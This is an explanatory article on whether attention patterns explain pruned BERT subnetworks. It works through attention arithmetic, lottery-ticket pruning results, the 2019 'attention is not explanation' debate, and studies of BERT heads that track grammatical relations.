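# Do attention patterns explain pruned BERT subnetworks? The evidence and the limits of attention as an explanation

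## BERT, attention heads and what an explanation would have to show

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns each word of a text into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. A small extra layer can use these vectors to, for example, sort film reviews into positive and negative or judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Information moves between words only in the model's 144 attention heads. For every input, each head produces an attention map, a square table of weights that records how much each word draws on every other word. These tables are easy to look at, and many researchers have treated them as a record of how the model works.

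In 2019 and 2020 several groups found that they could delete much of BERT, including whole attention heads, and keep most of its accuracy. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) found little support for the idea that the remaining heads are the ones that link linguistically related words, such as a verb and its object. If they were, their attention maps could help explain why those heads are enough. The same doubt applies to other language models, because nearly all current ones are transformers, which are networks built around attention.

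BERT is old but still widely used. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports that its smaller version, BERT-base, was downloaded 90 million times in March 2025. *NeoMME* (2026) lists several successors that handle longer texts and more languages. It also cites a matched comparison in which models of BERT's type did better than text-generating models on classification and retrieval but worse on generation.

### From text to prediction

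BERT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It also inserts the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end of each segment. BERT-base represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers and passes these vectors through 12 layers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Each layer has 12 attention heads followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that can transform the information the heads bring to a token but cannot move information between tokens.

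Both parts have residual connections, so the layer adds their results to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. If a head is deleted, the vector still passes through the layer, but without that head's addition.

BERT is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it learns from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia to predict tokens that have been hidden or altered and whether one passage followed another in the source. In fine-tuning, a user adds a new output layer for a particular task and trains the whole model on labelled examples. For a task with three possible answers, the new layer has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, compared with about 110 million in the rest of the model. A number called the seed determines the new layer's random starting weights and the order of the training examples, so two seeds give two somewhat different models. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the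 larger BERT was unstable on some small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the best run.

Most of the pruning experiments on BERT use GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets.

| Task | What the model has to judge | Training examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
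| SST-2 | Is this film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy, F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | correlation |
| QQP | Do two Quora questions mean the same? | 364,000 | accuracy, F1 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy |
| QNLI | Does this sentence contain the answer to the question? | 105,000 | accuracy |
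| RTE | Does one sentence entail another? | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow with the pronoun replaced by this noun? | 634 | accuracy |

Raw scores on these tasks can mislead. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 68% accuracy. WNLI is worse because some sentences appear in both the training and the development data with opposite labels, which lowers the score of a model that memorizes them. Devlin and colleagues left WNLI out of their averages.

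Wang and colleagues designed GLUE to favor models with general linguistic knowledge, but it is doubtful that it did. Models reached estimated human scores within about two years, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) recounts how follow-up work traced many of these scores to shortcuts (accidental regularities in the data). A high GLUE score therefore doesn't prove that a pruned BERT kept any knowledge of grammar.

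### One attention head by hand

The attention formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. A head computes three shorter vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value, each of 64 numbers in BERT-base. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the input, which gives one score per token. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is:

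**Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V**

Here d is the length of a key, which is 64 in BERT, so BERT divides each score by √64 = 8. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the weights are positive and sum to 1.

In a toy input of three tokens, "cats", "sleep" and [SEP], a head is building the new vector for "sleep". Suppose the dot products are 16 for [SEP], 8 for "cats" and 0 for "sleep" itself. Dividing by 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Without the division, [SEP] would have received 99.97% of the attention. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues introduced the scaling because they suspected that such values push the softmax to extremes where training has almost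 no gradient.

So far [SEP] looks like the token that matters. But the weights are only half of the calculation. The head still has to multiply them by the value vectors, add up the results and send the sum through an output matrix. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, point out that these operations are linear, so one can just as well apply the value and output matrices first. Each token x then has a transformed vector f(x), and the head's output is the sum of the terms α·f(x), where α is the attention weight. Let the transformed vectors in the example have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1:

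| Token | Score | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| cats | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| sleep | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |

[SEP] gets the most attention but contributes the least. "Cats" contributes about seven times as much, although its attention weight is little more than a third as large. The last column is the norm-weighted attention (a norm is a vector's length), which Kobayashi and colleagues proposed as a better measure after finding that BERT's own heads often give special tokens large weights but small contributions. The measure is still partial, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out when added, and the norm doesn't measure what later layers do with the sum.

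In BERT-base, the attention heads hold about 28 million weights and the MLPs about 57 million. Only half of the heads' weights produce the queries and keys that determine the attention maps. The other half determine what each head moves once its map is fixed. The maps therefore come directly from about a sixth of the weights in the layers.

### Pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Magnitude pruning removes the individual weights closest to zero, wherever they are in the network. Structured pruning removes whole components, which in BERT are attention heads and MLPs. Magnitude pruning typically removes some weights from the heads but leaves many heads in place, while structured pruning leaves a few intact heads whose attention maps one can inspect and compare with those of the deleted heads.

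In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) found that magnitude pruning could remove between 40% and 90% of BERT's weights, depending on the task. On MNLI, they removed 70%, reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tuned again. Accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 82.4% for the full model. Removing the same number of weights at random lowered accuracy to 67.5%, so it matters which weights are kept on MNLI.

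This experiment is based on the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, from the same starting weights and for no more steps. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained a network, pruned its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original starting values and trained again, usually over many rounds.

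On small image classifiers, the winning tickets were often 10–20% of the original network's size or less. Their starting values were essential. In one small network cut to 21% of its weights, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast as the same structure with new random values. Larger networks needed some training before any ticket appeared. In BERT, pre-training seems to provide that training, and "from the start" means from the pre-trained weights.

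Later theory gives a reason to be careful about reading meaning into the parts that survive pruning. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, proved that a large enough attention layer with random weights very probably contains a subnetwork that approximates any given attention layer, without training. The theorem does not describe BERT, because the width it requires grows slightly faster than the input dimension, which is 768 in BERT-base, and BERT's heads are only 64 wide. Still, it shows that choosing which parts to keep can itself create a function, so a subnetwork that works does not prove that the full model relied on the same parts.

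### What a claim about a head involves

Suppose a head survives pruning and its attention map connects verbs to their objects. Concluding from this that BERT solves the task by finding objects involves several claims that need different evidence.

One claim about an attention head is that its map matches a linguistic relation. To test this, researchers compare the map with a grammatical parser's output, and they need a baseline because many related words stand next to each other. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) did this for the heads of a translation model. The best head for going from a verb to its object was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for always guessing the most common relative position. From a noun to its adjective, the best head scored 74%, only two percentage points above the positional guess.

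Another claim is that the model depends on the head. An attention map cannot establish this, so testing it requires removing the head and measuring the damage. Voita and colleagues ran that test separately and could remove 38 of the 48 heads in the translation model's encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) with a loss of only 0.15 BLEU, a standard translation score. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a limit of this test. If two heads do the same job, removing either one does little harm, so both look unimportant until they are removed together.

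The strongest claim is that the attention weights show which input words caused the output. It can be false even when the other two are true. A model may need a head that links verbs to objects, but the weights can still be a poor guide to what the head passes on, as in the worked example. The vector at the position of "cats" in layer 8 also doesn't represent "cats" alone, because seven layers of attention have already mixed other tokens into it. A model can also depend heavily on a head that attends to [SEP] or to the next word and matches no grammatical relation.

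### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for this problem. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they argue that the dangerous case is one that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation of the prediction, and believes the explanation.

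People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human annotations as a test of faithfulness, because these show what a model should do rather than how it reasons. By that standard, a close match between an attention map and a parse tree is evidence that the map is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

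Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map over the input, such as an attention map, as a testable claim. Erasing the words it marks as most important should change the model's decision, and erasing those it marks as least important should not. The test assumes that each word contributes independently of the others, an assumption they report without endorsing. They also expect every method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose something. They therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which inputs.

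*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still takes this graded view, and adds that a check is useless unless it could also refute the explanation. One such check, from 2018, is to randomize the model's weights. If a method's explanations stay the same afterwards, the method was not explaining the model.

Testing whether attention patterns explain a pruned BERT subnetwork requires comparing its surviving heads with other heads. The surviving heads would have to show linguistic patterns more often than the deleted ones, and the model would have to perform worse with the same number of randomly chosen heads. If it performs about as well with the random heads, its accuracy does not depend on patterns found only in the surviving heads, even if their attention maps seem to follow grammatical relations.

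## The 2019 dispute over attention weights in text classifiers

Before the transformer existed, researchers added attention to recurrent networks for translation in 2014, and then to text classifiers. Each weight in these models corresponds to a word of the input, so many papers shaded each word of a film review or a hospital record by its weight and presented the result as the reason for the prediction. The belief behind these heat maps is that the words with high attention are responsible for the output.

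In *Attention is not Explanation* (February 2019), Jain and Wallace tested and rejected the belief that attention weights explain a model's predictions. Wallace had presented attention as an aid to interpretation a few years earlier. They reasoned that if attention weights are faithful explanations, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters (consistency), and very different weights should lead to a different prediction (exclusivity). The dispute that followed concerned both their results and whether these are the right tests.

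### One attention layer over a recurrent encoder

The models in question are much simpler than BERT. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and updates a running vector after each word. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards and joins their vectors, so each word gets a "hidden state" that can carry information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax and adds up the weighted hidden states. If hₜ is the hidden state of word t and αₜ its attention weight, a yes-or-no classifier computes

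**ŷ = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)**

where θ holds the weights of the output layer and σ turns the result into a probability. There is one attention weight per word, and nothing reaches the output without passing through the attention layer.

Jain and Wallace trained such models to classify film reviews by sentiment (SST and IMDb), sort news articles and newsgroup posts by topic, find diagnoses in hospital records, answer questions and recognize entailment. For comparison, they also trained a model with the same kind of attention layer on top of an averaging encoder, in which each hidden state depends only on its own word.

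### Consistency with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other ways to rank the words, gradients and leave-one-out. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in one input word, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted and the model is run again. They measured this change by the total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. If deleting a word changes a prediction from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.85 and 0.15, the TVD is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05.

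They used Kendall's τ to compare two rankings. It is the share of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings.

| Dataset (predicted class) | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
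|---|---|---|---|
| SST (negative) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| AG News (world) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Anemia (acute) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column matters most for the interpretation. Attention agrees fairly well with gradients when each hidden state represents one word, and much less well when a BiLSTM has mixed the words first. Jain and Wallace suspected this mixing was the reason. The whole review influences the hidden state at "waste", but the heat map assigns all of that state's weight to the one word.

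Kendall's τ may understate agreement on long texts because it counts every word, including the many irrelevant ones whose order is close to random. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, those two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more, except on SNLI, an entailment dataset. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention picks out the same few top words as the other measures and differs only in how it ranks the rest.

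### Exclusivity and adversarial attention

For the exclusivity test, Jain and Wallace froze the trained model, including its hidden states, and replaced only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights randomly, 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was tiny for many texts, even where one word had originally received most of the attention.

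They then searched for the worst case, which they called adversarial attention: weights as different as possible from the original ones that leave the prediction nearly unchanged. "Different" here means a high Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). For two sets of weights α₁ and α₂ with average m,

**JSD(α₁, α₂) = ½ KL(α₁ ‖ m) + ½ KL(α₂ ‖ m)**, where **KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₜ ln(pₜ / qₜ)**

The JSD is 0 for identical weights. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.693), if one set puts all its weight on "waste" and the other puts all its weight on "was". If three words have weights 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, swapping the largest and smallest gives a JSD of 0.43. The search maximized the JSD while keeping the TVD between the old and new predictions within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. In many cases, the JSD came close to its maximum.

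Jain and Wallace's main example is a review whose writer wondered after 15 minutes whether to leave the cinema and called the film a waste of time. The BiLSTM gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with high attention on "waste". The search found alternative weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the prediction was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006, and Kendall's τ between the original attention and the gradients was 0.29. Jain and Wallace concluded that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so the original heat map is misleading.

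*Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) explains why it is so easy to change the attention weights without changing the prediction. The output layer is linear, so θ · Σ αₜhₜ equals Σ αₜ(θ · hₜ), which means the model's score is a weighted average of the scores that the individual hidden states would get on their own. If those scores all lie between −4.7 and −4.5, every possible set of attention weights gives a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. If instead only "waste" carried evidence, with a score of −5 against 0 for every other word, a weight of 0.92 on it would also give about 0.01, but moving all the attention to "was" would raise the probability to 0.5.

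In an SST example that Tutek and Šnajder plotted, most words' hidden states in an ordinary BiLSTM gave nearly the final prediction by themselves. They then added a penalty during training that kept each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. On IMDb, the penalty lowered F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) by about one point. Shuffling the attention weights then lowered F1 by 43 points, compared with 13 in the ordinary model. The BiLSTM's insensitivity to its attention weights therefore comes largely from how it was trained, and can be reduced. Even the ordinary model's 13-point drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that any weights would work equally well.

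Jain and Wallace themselves found an exception when the model predicted diabetes from hospital records. Both shuffling the attention weights and the adversarial search changed its predictions substantially. They think this is because a few words in such records are nearly enough to determine the diagnosis.

### Removing attended items until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith gave attention an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (June 2019). They ignored the original words and checked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states that enter the attention layer. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 again, and ran the rest of the model. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, setting the 0.5 to zero changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The rescaling keeps the combined vector from shrinking to a size the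 output layer never received in training.

Serrano and Smith used four datasets with five or ten classes each. The classes were topics for Yahoo questions and ratings for IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Many of their models were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. They tested only the final attention layer.

Tests that removed a single item gave some support to attention as an explanation. In 8.9% of Yelp cases, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision and removing a random other sentence did not. In 1.9%, only removing the random sentence changed it. In 87.7%, neither removal did, and the figures for the other datasets were similar, even though these models usually attend to ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy is probably part of the reason. If three sentences of a question are plainly about sport, the model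 can lose any one of them without changing its decision.

Because items can be redundant, Serrano and Smith also removed them in groups, working down the ranking from the top and counting how many had to go before the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually beat a random order, but it did worse than ranking the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking found a smaller decision-flipping set for more than half of the test texts, and in all 16 it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. The gradient ranking may not find the smallest possible set either. Finding that set would take too much computation, because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text. But the comparison shows that the items with high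 attention were often not the ones the decision depended on.

The encoder mattered here too. Decisions flipped sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixed each word only with its near neighbors, than with a recurrent one. With no encoder they flipped much sooner still, and attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for the averaging encoder, despite a different test and mostly different data. I would put more weight on this agreement than on either paper's main claim. The attention layer itself seems to be a tolerable guide to importance, and most of the unreliability seems to come from the recurrent encoder beneath it.

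### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but raised two objections to the adversarial attention experiments.

One objection to Jain and Wallace's experiment is that attention is "not a primitive". A trained model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights separately for each text, and nobody had shown that any trained model would produce them. The search also had a lot of freedom. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so it could adjust 179 weights to keep one output number fixed.

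The other objection is that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention may provide one of several possible explanations. If a review contains several damning phrases and a heat map highlights one of them, the fact that another map could highlight a different phrase does not make the first map false.

Jain answered in a blog post, which he and Wiegreffe discussed four years later in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). He accepted both points and turned them into questions. If the weights mean nothing apart from the model that computes them, why do papers print heat maps for a few examples? And if several causes would each be enough, does attention identify the one the model used? The second question matters more, because identifying that cause is what separates a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one.

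Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests, which they ran on the yes-or-no classification tasks. They started by checking whether the models need attention at all, by training a BiLSTM whose attention weights were fixed to be equal:

| Dataset | F1, learned attention | F1, uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
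| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Learning the attention weights improved the score on AG News by 0.004. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from their later tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This rules out the AG News and 20 Newsgroups rows of the correlation table, the latter being the most striking, but does not affect the others.

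The next test measured how much attention weights vary without an adversarial search, by comparing eight models that differed only in their random seed. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. For hospital records of patients without diabetes, they varied widely from seed to seed, which makes it less impressive that an adversarial search could change them.

They then replaced the search with a trained adversary. This is a complete second model, with one set of parameters for all texts, that learns to copy the predictions of the base model while keeping its attention weights away from the base model's. For each text its loss is

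**L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)**

where a is the adversary, b is the base model, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. Such adversaries exist. On IMDb, one had an average JSD of 0.405 from the base model and an F1 of 0.906, as good as the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter stressed that their adversaries had to give up more accuracy in copying the predictions than Jain and Wallace's search did for the same change in attention. But their full results also include an IMDb adversary with a JSD of 0.615 and an F1 of 0.905, and one with a JSD of 0.691, practically the maximum, and an F1 of 0.888. Diabetes was harder to manipulate: there F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646.

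The last test reused the attention weights in a simpler model, a small network (MLP) that processes each word with no access to its neighbors. Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed a fixed set of weights on its words, in training and in testing, and measured how well it classified:

| Weights imposed on the word-level model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
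| Learned by the word-level model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the base BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the small model more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse than uniform ones on SST and IMDb. Anemia was the exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the data, which are skewed towards the positive class and contain a few predictive words, and to an adversary that had stayed closer to the base model.

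### How much each side established

Jain and Wallace showed that a heat map of attention weights over a BiLSTM's input doesn't reliably rank the words by importance, and that the prediction often doesn't depend on the particular weights shown. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed with more of this than their title, "Attention is not not Explanation", suggests. They wrote that the existence of adversarial attention distributions should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide one true, faithful explanation of a prediction.

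Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform-attention test is weaker than it looks, because it shows that a model can learn to manage without attention, not that a model trained with attention ignores it. Tutek and Šnajder instead trained a model with learned weights and flattened them afterwards. On 20 Newsgroups, its F1 fell by 9.8 points, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's model, which had uniform weights from the start, lost only 0.8. So the model trained with attention did rely on its learned weights on that dataset. The gap also supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's claim that the weights can't be treated as separate from the rest of the model, which adapts to whatever weights it trains with.

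The word-level test shows that ordinary training puts attention on useful words, so the weights are not arbitrary. This is not evidence that they are faithful, because weights can be useful to a second model without describing how the first one reached its decision. For example, the IMDb adversary scored 0.905 itself, but its attention weights lowered the word-level model's score to 0.700. A BiLSTM can evidently classify well while attending to poor words, presumably because the hidden state at each word already carries information from other words. Good accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the attention map is meaningful.

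Later work on the same kind of model reached a position between the two sides. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated how much information the hidden states at each attention rank carry about the model's output. With a BiLSTM and the type of attention used in most of the 2019 experiments, higher-ranked hidden states tended to be more informative, even in adversarially trained models. When the weights were close together, their order indicated little about how informative the states were. These results are averages over a whole test set and concern hidden states, so they don't show that a heat map explains the prediction for a single review. By 2023 Jain and Wiegreffe had agreed that attention in LSTMs can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, and that whether it is depends on the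 model and the dataset.

### Why the results do not transfer directly to BERT

Jain and Wallace limited their warning to recurrent models, and Serrano and Smith listed multi-head attention and self-attention among the things they had not tested. A BiLSTM classifier produces one set of attention weights per text, whereas BERT-base produces 144 for every token, or 2,880 for an input of 20 tokens, with no obvious one to show as a heat map. Jain and Wiegreffe mention the common shortcut of taking the attention from [CLS] in the last layer and combining the heads, but this discards nearly all of the sets of weights.

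Attention also does a different job in BERT than in the BiLSTM, where a recurrent encoder moves information between words and the attention layer only selects from the result. BERT has no recurrent encoder, so its attention heads have to move the information. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) repeated the uniform-attention test on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On MNLI, learned attention raised accuracy from 0.599 to 0.779 for DistilBERT, but only from 0.659 to 0.667 for the BiLSTM. On IMDb, DistilBERT gained only 0.011. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DistilBERT had learned attention during pre-training and uniform weights discard some of that learning. Still, a transformer that compares two sentences clearly needs its attention, while it was doubtful that several of the 2019 models needed theirs.

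The consistency test has a different problem, which is that it compares attention with other measures of importance, and those measures may not agree with each other. In Neely and colleagues' experiments, they agreed tolerably well in the BiLSTM, with an average τ of 0.43, but the average in DistilBERT was only 0.11. Attention agreed with them about equally badly in both models (0.18 and 0.17), but in DistilBERT that is no worse than the measures agree with each other. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the same group advised researchers to stop judging attention by rank correlation. Their argument also applies to the 2019 dispute, since two rankings can differ and both be reasonable, though the contrast between Jain and Wallace's two encoders is harder to explain this way.

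None of this makes attention in transformers more trustworthy. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) reports violation scores, where lower is better, of 0.309 for raw attention and 0.425 for random scores in non-transformer models. In transformers, the scores were 0.454 and 0.468, so attention was barely better than random on this measure, although it was clearly better on the others in the same comparison. The mixing problem may well get worse with depth. When Tutek and Šnajder stacked three LSTM layers instead of one, shuffling the attention weights on IMDb lowered F1 by 1.4 points instead of 13.4. They call these experiments preliminary, and LSTM layers differ from BERT layers, but BERT-base has 12 layers that mix information between words. Work from 2020 showed that adversarial attention exists for BERT too.

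The 2019 papers also dealt with a narrower question than the one about pruned subnetworks. They tested whether attention identifies the words behind a single prediction. A claim about the heads that survive pruning requires comparing heads, and these classifiers had only one attention head.

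## Linguistic patterns in BERT's attention maps, 2019

While some researchers argued over attention in small text classifiers, others examined BERT's 144 heads individually. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied what the heads had learned about language rather than why the model gives a particular answer. They would count a head that follows a grammatical relation as an important finding even if the model doesn't always use that head for a task. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) then tested whether fine-tuned models need such heads.

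### Heads that follow grammatical relations

A dependency parse links each word of a sentence to a parent word. In "the cat chased a mouse", "cat" is the subject of "chased", "mouse" is its object, and "the" is the determiner of "cat". Clark and colleagues ran pre-trained BERT-base on Wall Street Journal sentences annotated with such parses. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention from a head as that head's prediction. They tested every head in both directions, child to parent and parent to child, and compared the best one with the best fixed offset, such as always choosing the next word.

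In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) did much the same with the 384 heads of BERT-large and a different set of parsed English sentences. They ignored the direction of the links and added a BERT-large with random weights as a control. The table's first two columns of percentages come from Clark and colleagues, and the other three come from Htut and colleagues.

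| Relation | BERT-base, best head | Best fixed offset | BERT-large, best head | Best fixed offset | Random weights, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and verb | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Auxiliary and main verb | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 16.3 |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
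| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

The evidence is most convincing for objects. In both models, the best fixed offset finds the verb for about 40% of objects, and the best head finds it for more than 86%. For adjectives the gain is only five to seven points, and for compound nouns Clark and colleagues found practically none (70.4% against 70.2%). The random control is useful because the best of several hundred heads will score well partly by chance. With random weights, the best head scores no higher than 17% on these relations.

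No single head parses whole sentences. The best head in BERT-base found the right parent for 34.5% of all words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word to the right. Htut and colleagues also built the highest-scoring complete tree from each head's map. These trees were only slightly better than a simple right-branching tree, even though the algorithm received the correct root of each sentence. Htut and colleagues concluded that some BERT heads specialize in particular grammatical relations, but none captures the full structure of a sentence.

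The heads contain more grammar together than separately. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier that gives each head a weight and adds up the attention maps, and it found 61% of the parents. When the weights could also depend on the two words, it found 77%. The same classifier reached 30% on a BERT with random weights above its word embeddings, and a network given the words and their distance but no attention maps reached 58%. The maps therefore contain a good deal of English grammar. But the classifier learned how to combine them from parsed sentences, and the experiment doesn't show that BERT combines them in a similar way.

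Heads can also follow links that depend on meaning. When an expression such as "she" referred back to something, one head in layer 5 attended most to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. A rule-based system scored 69%, and choosing the nearest mention with the same main word scored 52%.

Fine-tuning changed these results little. Htut and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on CoLA, the grammaticality task, and found about the same accuracies as before. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the best head's accuracy on clauses that serve as subjects rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. But every percentage they report for that relation is a multiple of 1/27, so the data probably contained only about 27 such clauses, and the improvement may come from four of them.

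Both groups left out [CLS] and [SEP] when they looked for the most-attended word. Suppose the correct word is the verb, and a head gives 0.90 of its attention to [SEP], 0.06 to the verb and less than that to every other word. The head is still counted as correct. Clark and colleagues report that excluding these tokens makes little difference to the accuracy of most heads. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies, still objected to the practice, arguing that if attention to special tokens affects the output, attention between words is not enough to draw conclusions from.

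### Attention to [SEP] as a way of doing nothing

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia to measure how much attention the special tokens get. Each segment was two consecutive paragraphs with at most 128 tokens, two of them [SEP]. If a head spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens, the two [SEP] tokens together would receive 1/64, or 1.6%. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half. Heads in the early layers favored [CLS], and those in the last layers favored periods and commas.

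Four other heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, on average, and five put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no word gets more than about 10%, and their output is close to an average of the whole segment.

Clark and colleagues found that when heads build the new vector for [SEP], they give more than 90% of their attention to [SEP] tokens. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the attention to [SEP], which is that BERT collects information about a segment there for other heads to use. If it did, the heads should attend broadly over the segment when they build that vector.

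Clark et al. suggested that [SEP] serves as a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight when its input has nothing for it to link. Head 10 in layer 8, the best at linking objects to their verbs, fits this idea. Objects attend to their verbs in this head, and words that are not nouns attend mostly to [SEP].

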